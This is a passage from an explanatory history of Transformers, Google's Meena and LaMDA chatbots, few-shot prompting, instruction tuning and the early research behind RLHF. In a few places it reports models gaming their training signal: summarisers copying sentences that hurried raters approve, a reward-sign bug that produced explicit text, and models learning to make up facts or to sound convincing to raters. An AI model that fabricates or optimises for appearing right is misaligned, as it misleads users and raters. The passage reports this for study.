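By this formula, doubling the parameters lowers the loss by about 5%, and multiplying them by ten lowers it by 16%. Those improvements are small for the money, but they were predictable over a wide range of sizes, which made training a very large model less risky. Training GPT-3 took about $3.1\times10^{23}$ operations, some 14,000 times as many as the big translation model of 2017. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind found that models sized by these laws were too large for the amount of text they were trained on, but agreed that more computation brought predictable gains.

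Kaplan and colleagues also found that Transformers and LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of a text about equally well. The LSTMs stopped benefiting from extra context after fewer than 100 tokens, while the Transformers kept improving throughout the 1,024-token window. On NVIDIA's 2024 panel, Shazeer compared recurrent networks to the steam engine and Transformers to internal combustion, which implies that recurrent networks might have achieved the same results with more difficulty. But Kaplan's comparison suggests that, on long texts, the LSTMs of the time had a more serious problem than slow training.

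The same approach works on anything that can be written as a sequence. In *Generating Long Sequences with Sparse Transformers* (2019), Child, Gray and colleagues used one architecture for images, audio and text, reading all three as raw bytes. They cut the number of comparisons from $n^2$ to roughly $n\sqrt{n}$ by letting each position attend to only some of the earlier ones. For a sequence of 10,000 bytes, that means about a million comparisons instead of 100 million. GPT-3 had similar sparse layers. In 2020 a Google team divided pictures into small squares, treated each square as a token, and matched or beat the best convolutional networks at classifying images. In USC Viterbi's *USC Alumni Paved Path for ChatGPT* (2023), Vaswani says he wanted a single model for all these types of data when he began work in 2016.

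### Meena and LaMDA

Google had a capable chatbot almost three years before ChatGPT. In January 2020 a team that included Daniel De Freitas presented Meena, a Transformer with 2.6 billion parameters trained on 40 billion words of public social media conversations. Human raters judged whether each reply made sense and whether it was specific to the conversation. If someone says "I love tennis", the reply "That's nice" makes sense but isn't specific. Averaged over the two questions, Meena scored 79%, people scored 86%, and the best of the other chatbots tested scored 56%. Google didn't offer a public demonstration, saying it wanted to work on safety and bias first.

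Meena's successor, LaMDA, was a decoder-only model with up to 137 billion parameters. Google announced it in May 2021 and published the details in January 2022. The researchers fine-tuned it on human judgements, but they didn't use reinforcement learning:

1. Crowdworkers talked to the model and rated its replies for sense, specificity, interest and safety.
2. The researchers trained LaMDA to predict these ratings as well as to write replies.
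3. They used the predictions to select about 800,000 good turns from 2.5 million turns of existing dialogue, and fine-tuned the model on those.
4. In conversation, LaMDA wrote several candidate replies, discarded any with a low predicted safety rating, and ranked the others by

$$\text{score} = 3\,P(\text{sensible}) + P(\text{specific}) + P(\text{interesting})$$

A vague reply with probabilities of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1 scores 3.0 and ranks below a more specific reply with probabilities of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.3, which scores 3.5. The ratings determined which text the model learned from and which reply the user saw. In RLHF, by contrast, the predicted rating is a reward that directly changes how the model writes.

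The researchers also taught LaMDA to consult a search system, a calculator and a translator before it replied. This reduced invented facts. Known sources supported about 73% of the replies that made claims about the outside world, up from about 58%. More than a quarter still lacked such support, which would have been a serious problem for a company that people use to look things up.

De Freitas and Shazeer, who had worked on both chatbots, wanted to release one. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2023 that executives had turned them down repeatedly, at least once because the program didn't meet Google's standards for safety and fairness. Both left in 2021 and founded the chatbot company Character.AI. In August 2022, Google began letting small groups of the public try limited LaMDA demonstrations. It opened access to its chatbot Bard, initially based on LaMDA, in March 2023, almost four months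 after ChatGPT became available.

### Did Google fail to understand what it had?

Some people at Google saw the Transformer's potential early, although Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Wired that he didn't think anyone there had realised what the paper meant. Besides BERT, Meena and LaMDA, Google built T5 in 2019, a text model with 11 billion parameters, about seven times as many as GPT-2. Uszkoreit told Wired that it was clear to the group that Transformers could do remarkable things, and that Google could probably have had a model like GPT-3 in 2019 or 2020. He found it harder to explain why the company did so little with the technology.

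Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, gives an explanation more favorable to the company. NDTV quotes him crediting OpenAI with releasing its chatbot first. He says Google's chatbot still had too many problems, but that the company would probably have launched it "maybe a few months down the line". LaMDA's factual errors support his point about quality. But a delay of a few months in late 2022 doesn't explain why Google had kept its chatbots from the public since early 2020. Pichai has also told Wired that going first might not have worked out as well for Google.

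Google co-founder Sergey Brin is more critical. In Search Engine Land's *Sergey Brin*, he says Google "for sure messed up" by investing too little after the Transformer paper, and was "too scared to bring it to people" because chatbots say dumb things. His account is more convincing than Altman's, partly because Brin is criticising his own company, while Altman is criticising a competitor. It also fits the record better, because Google's researchers saw the potential early but the company was slow to scale up dialogue models and unwilling to risk releasing them.

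The fear had some basis. In February 2023 an advertisement for Bard contained a mistake about a space telescope, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. OpenAI had been cautious too, and held back the largest version of GPT-2 for nine months. But it had no search business to protect, and people expected less from a small company's research preview than from an answer by Google.

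### Where the eight authors went

All eight authors had left Google by the end of 2023. Shazeer returned in 2024 to help lead work on Gemini, the company's main family of models, but stayed less than two years. The deal that brought him back cost Google more than $2 billion, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026).

| Researcher | Main moves since the paper |
|---|---|
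| Ashish Vaswani | Co-founded Adept and then Essential AI; joined Nvidia in June 2026, when it hired Essential AI's team |
| Noam Shazeer | Co-founded Character.AI in 2021; returned to Google in 2024; left for OpenAI in June 2026 |
| Niki Parmar | Co-founded Adept and Essential AI with Vaswani; joined Anthropic in 2024 |
| Jakob Uszkoreit | Co-founded Inceptive in 2021, to design RNA molecules for medicines |
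| Llion Jones | Co-founded Sakana AI, a research company in Tokyo, in 2023 |
| Aidan Gomez | Co-founded Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, in 2019 |
| Łukasz Kaiser | Joined OpenAI in 2021 |
| Illia Polosukhin | Co-founded NEAR in 2017, which began as an AI company and turned to blockchain software |

Axios treats Nvidia's hiring of Vaswani's team in June 2026 as the expected consolidation of start-ups, but Shazeer's departure that same month as a real defection from one leading laboratory to another. A month later, Axios' *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* (2026) counted him among several prominent researchers whom Google had lost to competitors. Altman had wanted to hire Shazeer since OpenAI's earliest days, and replied "Only took 10 years" to Shazeer's announcement (Moyo, *OpenAI hires Google AI chief Noam Shazeer*, 2026).

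## Why is a raw next-token predictor hard to use as an assistant?

GPT-3 could translate and answer trivia questions, but it often responded to a plain request with something other than an answer. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), the announcement of InstructGPT, attributes this to GPT-3's training, which taught it to predict the next word of internet text rather than to do what a user wants. In OpenAI's example, GPT-3 received the prompt "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences." It continued with "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old", followed by similar requests about relativity, the big bang and evolution.

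As a prediction, this is reasonable. The web has plenty of worksheets and lists of essay topics, where one instruction usually follows another. If $d$ stands for the kind of document that the prompt seems to come from, the model's probabilities behave roughly like

$$p(\text{next}\mid\text{prompt}) = \sum_d p(d\mid\text{prompt})\;p(\text{next}\mid\text{prompt}, d)$$

Suppose there is a 70% chance that the moon-landing request is a line from a list and a 30% chance that it is a question that someone goes on to answer. A well-trained model should then continue the list about 70% of the time. The model doesn't calculate this sum explicitly, but the formula helps explain the remedies. A longer prompt can make a helpful kind of document more likely, while fine-tuning changes the probabilities themselves.

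In the GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) had already written that their training objective weights every token equally, regardless of importance. They thought a virtual assistant might be better understood as taking actions towards a goal, and suggested learning the objective from people. By 2022 the mismatch was also a commercial problem for OpenAI because, according to Fortune (2022), access to GPT models was its only commercial product.

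### Missed requests, false answers and harmful text

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how language models fail to follow instructions, make up facts, and produce biased or toxic text. These problems have different causes, so fixing one may do little to fix the others.

A model can miss a request even when it is able to carry it out. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) asked LaMDA's base model to translate "The dog runs." into French, and it continued with "The dog runs after the cat". In slides from a 2025 University of Washington course, a model given "What is 2+2?" continues with more sums. When the question is placed between "Q:" and "A:", the model outputs "Four. But when you differentiate it, it becomes 0", followed by a question in Chinese about catching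 up with light.

The most likely text can be false. If people online repeat a misconception more often than they correct it, a good predictor will repeat it too. Researchers designed TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, so that larger models would do worse on it. A model that has learned nothing about a subject still has to assign probabilities to tokens, and a plausible name or date fits the text better than nonsense. Ouyang and colleagues found that GPT-3 made something up 41% of the time in tasks such as summarising, where the answer should contain only information from the supplied text.

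The model also learns to predict harmful text. Brown and colleagues gave GPT-3 phrases such as "The detective was a" and found that 83% of 388 occupations were more likely to be followed by a male word than a female one. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) found that toxicity rose steadily with model size, even after harmless prompts. They measured toxicity with an automatic detector, and such detectors have biases, but the trend gives little reason to expect a bigger model to solve the problem.

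### Few-shot prompting

Few-shot prompting mainly helps with missed requests. The user puts some solved examples in the prompt and leaves the last one unfinished:

```
bread => pain
window => fenêtre
horse => cheval
cheese =>
```

Almost any document that contained these lines would continue with the French word for cheese, so "fromage" becomes by far the most likely continuation. Brown and colleagues typically used 10 to 100 examples, as many as fitted into GPT-3's window of 2,048 tokens. They called the method one-shot when the prompt had a single example, and zero-shot when it had only an instruction.

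Adding examples to the prompt can have a large effect. LaMDA's base model scored 7.2 BLEU from French to English without examples and 34.7 with five, according to Wei and colleagues. Five examples can't teach a model French, so it must have learned to translate during pretraining, and the examples made clear which task the prompt called for. The gain was smaller on trivia, where the question itself makes the task clear. GPT-3 answered 64.3% of questions correctly with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with 64. Brown and colleagues left open whether models ever learn a new task from a prompt or only recognise tasks from their training.

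Prompting with examples requires somebody to write them for every task, and they use up part of the context window. Instructions alone were unreliable. In *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021) tried ten wordings of a test in which GPT-3 had to decide whether one sentence follows from another. One wording gave 58.8% accuracy, but the median for the other nine was 53%, barely better than guessing.

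### A prompt for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant

At Anthropic, Askell and colleagues used a prompt to define an assistant's general character instead of a single task. They wanted the assistant to be helpful (it tries to do what the user asks), honest (it gives accurate information and admits uncertainty) and harmless (it isn't offensive and refuses to help with dangerous acts). Two of them wrote 14 fictional conversations, totaling 4,600 words, with an assistant who is always polite, helpful and accurate. The user's question comes after these conversations, so the most likely continuation is another answer in the same style.

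They tested this on models of up to 52 billion parameters. On about 200 pairs of answers, models with the prompt were better at picking the more helpful, honest or harmless one. The prompt improved their results on harmlessness even though none of its 14 conversations shows the assistant refusing anything. It also reduced toxicity, and when the input was toxic, the reduction grew with model size. Small models wrote worse code with the prompt, perhaps because it confused them, but the two largest wrote better code.

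Askell and colleagues found that people slightly preferred models given the full prompt to models given a prompt with a single conversation. They didn't include models without a prompt, which would rarely have kept to the format of a conversation, so their experiment doesn't fully support their claim that people significantly preferred the prompted models.

A prompt of 4,600 words also takes up memory and computation every time the model answers. To avoid this, Askell and colleagues introduced context distillation, which trains a model to behave without the prompt as the original does with it:

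$$L(\theta) = D_{KL}\big(p_0(X\mid C)\;\|\;p_\theta(X)\big)$$

Here $C$ is the prompt, $X$ is ordinary text, $p_0$ is the original model and $p_\theta$ is the one in training. $D_{KL}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the second set of probabilities is from the first. Simply fine-tuning on the prompt has a different effect. A model that has just read the numbers from 1 to 63 expects 64, but a model fine-tuned on that list doesn't expect a new text to begin with 64. Distillation worked nearly as well as the prompt itself. People preferred the prompted model to the distilled one about 53% of the time.

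Even with better writing, the method can produce a model that implies it can book a flight, because it imitates an honest human assistant who could. Askell and colleagues wanted the model to be honest about its own abilities, which it can't learn by copying a person. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic's researchers called the earlier work "step zero".

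### Instruction tuning in FLAN and T0

Wei and colleagues at Google changed the model itself by fine-tuning LaMDA's base model on instructions paired with correct answers. They called the result FLAN. To make the instructions, they wrote ten templates for each of 62 existing datasets of inputs and correct outputs. A template could turn the pair "The dog runs." and "Le chien court." into a request to translate the English sentence, with the French one as the answer. Up to three templates per dataset reversed the task, for example by asking for a film review instead of asking whether a review was positive.

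To test whether FLAN could follow unfamiliar types of instruction, the researchers sorted the datasets into 12 clusters by task type. For each cluster they tested, they trained a separate model and left that cluster out of its instruction tuning. The translation score below therefore comes from a model whose instruction tuning included no translation. The prompts behind these scores contained no examples.

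| Test | Base model | FLAN | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| French to English (BLEU) | 7.2 | 35.5 | 21.2 |
| OpenBookQA, elementary science (% correct) | 41.8 | 77.4 | 57.6 |
| RTE, whether one sentence follows from another (% correct) | 73.3 | 78.3 | 63.5 |
| ANLI R3, a harder test of the same kind (% correct) | 39.3 | 47.0 | 34.5 |
| Winogrande, what a word refers to (% correct) | 68.3 | 67.3 | 70.2 |

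FLAN beat zero-shot GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when using the best template for each. Its translation score is close to the 34.7 that the base model reached with five examples, so here instruction tuning seems to have replaced the examples rather than taught the model more French. Instruction tuning didn't help much with tests like Winogrande, which are already written as text to complete. FLAN beat its base model on only three of seven such tasks.

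The instructions themselves mattered. When Wei and colleagues fine-tuned on bare inputs and outputs instead, the average score over four held-out task clusters fell from 55.2 to 37.3. The benefit also depended on model size, since instruction tuning made models of 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at unfamiliar tasks.

Sanh and colleagues got a different result with T0, an encoder-decoder with 11 billion parameters based on Google's T5. They held out four types of task at once:

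- deciding whether one sentence follows from another,
- working out what a word refers to,
- choosing the right sense of a word, and
- completing a sentence or story.

T0 matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 held-out datasets at about a sixteenth of the size, and even a version with 3 billion parameters benefited from the training. Sanh and colleagues suggest that the results may differ from FLAN's because T5 was pretrained to fill gaps in text, or because their prompts were more varied, but neither paper shows which explanation is right. Thirty-six people contributed prompts, including one in which a Quora administrator asks whether two questions are similar enough to merge. Using more prompts per dataset made T0 better and less sensitive to wording, whereas extra templates made almost no difference to FLAN.

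FLAN and T0 also learned from tasks researchers had chosen because they are easy to score, but customers wanted other things. Ouyang and colleagues found that writing and brainstorming made up 57% of a sample of requests to OpenAI's models, while classification made up only 3.5%. Versions of GPT-3 trained on the FLAN and T0 data did slightly worse on customers' prompts than a version fine-tuned on answers people had written for such prompts.

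### What imitation leaves out

Supervised fine-tuning on good answers teaches a model to recognise requests and respond in a suitable format and tone. It isn't obvious why reinforcement learning should work better than these demonstrations, and Goldberg (2023) wrote in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* that this had puzzled him for a while.

One reason is that the loss treats all the tokens in an answer alike. Suppose the question is "What is the capital of Australia?" and the demonstration answer is "It is Canberra." Model A gives "It" a probability of 0.5 and "Canberra" 0.9, while model B gives "It" 0.9 and "Canberra" 0.5. If they agree on the other tokens, their losses are equal, since both add $-\log 0.5 - \log 0.9 \approx 0.80$ nats. But A's 0.5 only reflects other ways to begin the answer, while B's 0.5 means it may name the wrong city up to half the time.

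A demonstration also doesn't show which of two other answers is better. Training on "It is Canberra" lowers the probability of other answers as a group, without distinguishing "Canberra, of course" from "Sydney". Askell and colleagues tested how much this matters by training models to pick the better of two texts, either by imitating good texts or by learning from comparisons. Comparisons worked far better for summaries, whose quality is a matter of degree, but made little difference for code judged only by whether it passes its tests. The experiment tested judging rather than writing, but it suggests that imitation is weakest on open-ended requests, which made up most of what customers sent to OpenAI.

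John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in an April 2023 talk at Berkeley that training a model to imitate human-written answers can teach it to make things up. His example, reported by The Decoder, is a question about the name of the Han Solo spin-off film, paired with the answer "Solo". If the model learned this fact in pretraining, it learns to answer from what it knows. Otherwise, it learns to supply a name without any basis, and may do the same with other questions. The person writing the answer usually can't tell whether the model knows it.

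Schulman thought a model could learn how to express doubt from demonstrations and when to express it from reinforcement learning. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −2. A model that is right with probability $p$ gains by answering only if $p - 2(1-p) > 0$, or $p > 2/3$. But human preferences are a less exact reward, because people tend to approve of "what's convincing, what sounds right", as Schulman put it.

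Later experiments support the first part of his argument. In 2024 Zorik Gekhman and colleagues at the Technion and Google fine-tuned a model on factual questions and varied how many of the answers were new to it. The model learned the new facts slowly, and as it learned more of them, it gave more wrong answers about things it had known before. Stopping the training early prevented most of the damage. That same year Katie Kang and colleagues at Berkeley found that a model's answers to unfamiliar questions resemble the answers it was fine-tuned to give when a question was unfamiliar. If those answers were "I don't know", the model tended to say that too.

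Imitating demonstrations can't be the only cause of made-up facts, since GPT-3 produced them before any fine-tuning. These experiments also don't show that reinforcement learning is the only solution. Developers can test which questions a model gets right, then write demonstrations that admit ignorance on the rest, but they have to repeat the test for each new model.

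## Where did learning from human preferences come from?

Reinforcement learning needs a score for each answer, and people don't give scores very consistently. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes an early version of experiments at OpenAI in which workers rated texts from 1 to 10. Two good workers would often use the scale differently, and scores drifted during training as the workers got used to the model's changing output. Asking workers which text is best avoids much of this, but it produces choices rather than scores. Statisticians had worked out how to turn choices into scores long before anyone needed to do so for language models.

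### Scores from comparisons

The standard method is the Bradley–Terry model, named after a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. It gives each item $i$ a hidden score $s_i$ and assumes that people choose $i$ over $j$ with probability

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_i}+e^{s_j}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_i-s_j)}}$$

Suppose tasters choose soup A over soup B 75% of the time, and B over C two thirds of the time. The gap between the scores of A and B is then $\log 3 \approx 1.10$, and the gap between B and C is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. Adding them gives a gap of 1.79 between A and C, so the model predicts that tasters will choose A over C about 86% of the time, even if nobody has compared the two. Only the gaps matter, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change the predictions. The model assumes that one scale explains all the choices, so it can't represent tasters who usually prefer A to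 B, B to C and C to A.

Zermelo documented this model in 1928, and Bradley and Terry later rediscovered it independently, according to *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (2023). The Elo ratings of chess players are closely related to it. In *Paired Comparisons*, a later overview, Bradley names food technology, marketing research and sport as the most notable uses of such comparisons. In RLHF, the items being compared are answers. The reward model computes each score from the answer's text, so it can score answers that nobody has compared.

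### Rewarding an agent directly

Other researchers had people give rewards instead of comparisons. An early example was Cobot, a program in the text-based virtual world LambdaMOO that learned when to speak up from users' rewards and punishments. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) calls it the first software agent to learn from both rewards and punishments. Cobot fed the rewards directly into a reinforcement learning algorithm, an approach that works only while people keep supplying them.

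Knox and Stone (2008), in *TAMER*, had the program learn to predict the rewards. They tested it on Tetris. A person watches each piece land and signals approval or disapproval, and the program fits a linear model to these signals:

$$\hat r = w_1\,\Delta f_1 + \dots + w_n\,\Delta f_n$$

Each $\Delta f_i$ is how much a move changes some feature of the board, such as the height of a column or the number of holes. If the model predicts a reward of 0.2 and the trainer gives 1, the program adjusts the weights in proportion to the error of 0.8. It then picks the move with the highest predicted reward, and can keep playing after the trainer leaves.

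Nine people, four of them with no background in computer science, trained agents. By the third game, their agents cleared about 66 lines on average. The fastest learner in the comparison without human help cleared 5 lines by then and peaked at 50 after 120 games. Most trainers stopped by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve the agent any further. Human reward made learning quick, but slower methods did far better in the end, and one reached 586,103 lines after 3,000 games.

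TAMER has a learned model of human reward, which is half of RLHF, but it lacks the other half, reinforcement learning. The program looks only one move ahead, on the assumption that the trainer has already considered the long-term consequences, and Knox and Stone write that it shouldn't be seen as a reinforcement learning algorithm.

### Learning from rankings

Robotics researchers began using comparisons because some behaviour is easy to recognise but hard to demonstrate. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag wrote *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (2011) with swarms of small robots in mind. Nobody can steer a whole swarm by hand to show it what to do, but an expert can watch two attempts and pick the better one.

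Their robot tries out a policy, and the expert ranks it against earlier ones. The program describes each policy by a list $\mu$, which records the fraction of time that the robot spent in each kind of situation, as judged from its own sensor and motor readings. It then looks for weights $w$ such that

$$w\cdot\mu_{\text{better}} \;\ge\; w\cdot\mu_{\text{worse}} + 1$$

for as many of the expert's rankings as possible. If the expert prefers a robot that spends 30% of its time facing a wall to one that spends 80%, facing a wall gets a low weight. An evolutionary search then generates new policies, favouring those with a high score $w\cdot\mu$ and those that differ from what the expert has already seen, and the robot demonstrates the best candidate.

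In a maze, the robot reached its goal after demonstrating 39 policies on average, compared with 140 when the expert had to judge every candidate. However, the "expert" was a rule that ranked robots higher for getting closer to the goal or reaching it sooner. The experiment shows that rankings contain enough information to learn from, but not whether people can supply them reliably.

A year later, Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues gave the field a formal framework in *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They objected to made-up numbers, such as the reward of −60 that one medical study had assigned to a patient's death. Chess annotators, by contrast, mark a blunder with "??" and an excellent move with "!!" without giving either a point value. The framework starts from preferences between trajectories (sequences of situations and actions) and allows for pairs that can't be ranked,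 as when one treatment is better in one respect and worse in another. Their program learned to rank the actions available in each situation without a reward model, using preferences derived from calculated outcomes rather than from people.

Also in 2012, Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli showed an expert short runs of two policies from the same starting point and asked which run was better. Their program, described in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, used the answers to estimate the target policy that the expert was assumed to have in mind. It chose which runs to compare, aiming to ask as few questions as possible.

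### Atari games and a backflip

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, combined these ideas with deep neural networks. Their system has a policy network, which plays a game or moves a simulated robot, and a reward network, which predicts what people would like. Three processes run at the same time:

1. The policy acts, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains it to collect as much predicted reward as possible.
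2. The system cuts pairs of clips, one to two seconds long, from the policy's recent behaviour. A person picks the better clip, calls them equal, or says that they can't be compared.
3. The reward network trains on all the choices collected so far.

The reward network gives a number $\hat r$ to every moment, and the Bradley–Terry formula turns the totals for two clips $\sigma^1$ and $\sigma^2$ into a prediction:

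$$\hat P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{\exp\sum_t \hat r(o^1_t,a^1_t)}{\exp\sum_t \hat r(o^1_t,a^1_t)+\exp\sum_t \hat r(o^2_t,a^2_t)}$$

where $o_t$ is what the policy observes at step $t$ and $a_t$ is what it does. If the totals are 2 and 1, the formula predicts that a person will choose the first clip 73% of the time. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random one time in ten, which lowers this to 71%. They usually trained three reward networks and averaged them, and asked people about the pairs on which the three disagreed most. In some tasks, choosing questions this way turned out to be worse than choosing them at random.

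Most of the experiments used tasks with a known reward, which the researchers hid from the system and used only to measure the results. On eight simulated robot tasks, training with 700 human comparisons worked nearly as well as ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward. Seven Atari games were harder, even with 5,500 comparisons each. In Q*bert, the system trained on human choices never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, it beat the same kind of algorithm trained on the real score, because people gave credit for getting closer to other cars, while the score counts only overtaking. Each result with human feedback comes from a single run, so small differences mean little.

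A one-legged simulated robot learned to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time, even though the task had no known reward. It learned from 900 comparisons made in less than an hour. Another robot learned to run on one leg from 800 comparisons. The researchers made the comparisons for both behaviors themselves. The evidence that non-experts can teach such a system comes from the other tasks, where contractors given one or two sentences of instructions made most of the comparisons.

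People saw only a small fraction of the agent's interactions, which Christiano and colleagues put at less than 1% in the preprint and about 0.1% in the abstract in the conference proceedings. This made the method affordable. They estimated that 5,000 comparisons cost about $36 at the US minimum wage and that the computing for an Atari run cost about $25.

Collecting comparisons throughout training also mattered. When the researchers collected them all at the start, the reward network was not trained on the behaviour that the policy developed later. In Pong, one policy trained this way learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which produced endless rallies.

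### What was new in 2017

Christiano and colleagues credit earlier work for the basic idea. They cite ten papers from 2011 to 2016 on reinforcement learning from human ratings or rankings, and write that their algorithm follows the same basic approach as two papers by Akrour's group, including *APRIL* (2012). Their way of asking for feedback closely follows Wilson's.

| Work | Feedback | What the program learned | Source of feedback in the experiments |
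|---|---|---|---|
| Knox and Stone, 2008 | Reward for a single move | The trainer's reward | Nine people |
| Akrour and colleagues, 2011 | Ranking of whole policies | A score for policies | A rule |
| Fürnkranz and colleagues, 2012 | Preferences between trajectories | A ranking of actions | Calculated outcomes |
| Wilson and colleagues, 2012 | Choice between two short runs | A hidden target policy | Simulated answers |
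| Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | Choice between two clips | A reward for each moment | Contractors and the researchers |

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) describes its main contribution as scaling human feedback up to deep reinforcement learning. The systems in *APRIL* and its successor handled at most four degrees of freedom and assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of hand-chosen features. The 2017 system controlled robots with dozens of degrees of freedom and learned Atari games from the screen. Akrour's later experiments asked people to compare whole trajectories. The 2017 system asked about short clips, which helped it use about a hundred times as many comparisons with less than ten times as much human time.

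An outside survey, *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019), similarly describes the 2017 work as an extension of earlier preference-based methods to deep networks. A few months after that work, *Deep TAMER* (2017) extended the direct-reward approach to deep networks as well. Nine people each spent 15 minutes training an agent to play Atari Bowling, and every agent ended up at least as good as its trainer.

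### From games to text

In 2018 some of the same researchers added human demonstrations to the comparisons, still in Atari games (*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*). In September 2019 Ziegler and colleagues moved to language models, training a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters on four tasks. Two were to continue a passage from a novel, either in a happy way or with vivid physical description. The other two were to summarise Reddit posts and news articles.

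Reading the original text took most of a worker's time, so each worker compared four continuations of it and chose the best. The reward model was a copy of GPT-2 with a new output, so it started with what GPT-2 had learned about language. To train the policy, the researchers used PPO, a newer reinforcement learning algorithm than those in the 2017 paper. They also added a KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to the original model's way of writing. Without it, a model rewarded for cheerfulness wrote strings of disconnected words. The researchers credit the penalty to Jaques and colleagues, who had used it in 2017 with rewards based on music theory and in 2019 on dialogue.

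The style tasks needed only 5,000 comparisons. People preferred the trained model's happy continuations to the original model's 88% of the time, and its descriptive ones 86% of the time, and using 20,000 comparisons made little difference. Summaries took 60,000 comparisons, and the results were odd:

| | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred to the human-written summary | 96% | 84% |
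| Preferred to the article's first three sentences | 45% | 40% |
| Sentences copied whole from the source | 71% | 98% |

The model had learned to summarise by copying sentences from the source text. It skipped openings such as "hi" and "hello", though the original GPT-2 did that too. Copying also kept the summaries truthful. The researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind and found 26 accurate for Reddit and 29 for news. A model fine-tuned on human-written summaries got 8 and 19 right, often because it mixed up names. The instructions told workers to penalise false statements but didn't mention copying, and a worker in a hurry can check a copied sentence very quickly. When picking the best of four Reddit summaries, a researcher and a worker agreed only about 40% of the time, and two researchers about 60%. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) says that the model matched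 the workers' preferences, which "did not always match our own".

In one training run, a change to the code flipped the sign of the reward, so training rewarded the text people would like least. This would normally have produced gibberish, but the same bug flipped the sign of the KL penalty, and the model kept writing natural language. Because workers had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep and noticed only when the training had finished. They suggested giving workers a way to stop a run, like the cord that lets Toyota's staff halt an assembly line.

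### Summaries that people preferred

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues tried to fix the earlier problems with labelling. They collected comparisons in large batches between training rounds, answered workers' questions in a shared chat room and checked the workers' judgements throughout. Workers now agreed with researchers 77% of the time on which of two summaries was better, about as often as researchers agreed with each other (73%). The team also used larger models, in the style of GPT-3, and fine-tuned them on human-written summaries before reinforcement learning.

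Training on 64,832 comparisons of Reddit post summaries gave much better results. People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times that size trained only to imitate human summaries. For a 6.7-billion-parameter feedback model, the figure was about 65% after a correction for length, which lowered it by about 5 points. On a seven-point scale, 45% of this larger model's summaries got the top score, compared with 23% of the human ones. It also summarised news articles almost as well as a model of the same size trained on news summaries, although its summarisation training used only Reddit posts.

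The human summaries were fairly easy to beat because Reddit users, not professional editors, had written them as "TL;DR" lines for their own posts. In one example, a nervous 20-year-old asks for tips before a first ever date, a bicycle ride to the beach. The poster's summary reads "First date after 3 years in a relationship", which leaves out the cycling and could easily mislead a reader. The model's summary includes the cycling and describes the date correctly.

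The comparison with imitation is also not quite fair. Workers spent thousands of hours comparing summaries, and Stiennon and colleagues couldn't afford to have them spend as long writing good summaries for the other model to imitate. Some of the advantage may therefore come from the extra human effort. The team also changed the labelling, model size and starting point all at once, so it's hard to tell which change stopped the copying. The starting point probably helped, because the 2019 models that began from supervised fine-tuning also copied far less.

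### Did OpenAI invent RLHF?

Strictly speaking, OpenAI did not invent learning from human preferences. The formula that links scores to choices is older than computers, and Cobot did reinforcement learning from human feedback years before OpenAI existed. TAMER learned a model of human reward in 2008. In 2011, Akrour's group used a loop that showed people behaviour, asked which they preferred, updated a score and searched for something better.

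None of the early systems in the table combined comparisons by real people, a learned reward and a full reinforcement learning algorithm, and none could handle anything as complicated as an Atari screen. The 2017 system did both, and showed that this took little human time. It was a substantial piece of engineering, and today's RLHF descends directly from it. But OpenAI did not build it alone. On the conference paper by Christiano and colleagues, Christiano and Amodei list OpenAI as their affiliation, Leike, Martic and Legg list DeepMind, and Brown lists Google Brain, so four of the six worked for Google or its sister company. In its own announcement, *Learning from human preferences* (Amodei, Christiano and Ray, 2017), OpenAI says it developed the algorithm with DeepMind's safety team.

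OpenAI's strongest claim to originality is in applying the method to large language models, where the policy and the reward model both start from a pretrained network and a penalty keeps the policy close to its starting point. But in the same month that Ziegler and colleagues published OpenAI's version, Böhm and colleagues published a summariser trained by reinforcement learning on a reward learned from human ratings. Ziegler's paper cites it as concurrent work. Böhm's group used 2,500 rated summaries, while OpenAI used tens of thousands of comparisons, much larger models and more than one kind of task. By the end of 2020 OpenAI had a working recipe for one narrow task, but had not yet shown that it would work for whatever a user might type.

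## How does RLHF train a language model?

InstructGPT set the pattern for most later RLHF. OpenAI took the procedure from its work on summaries and applied it to prompts of every kind. Ouyang and colleagues trained versions of GPT-3 with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters in three stages:

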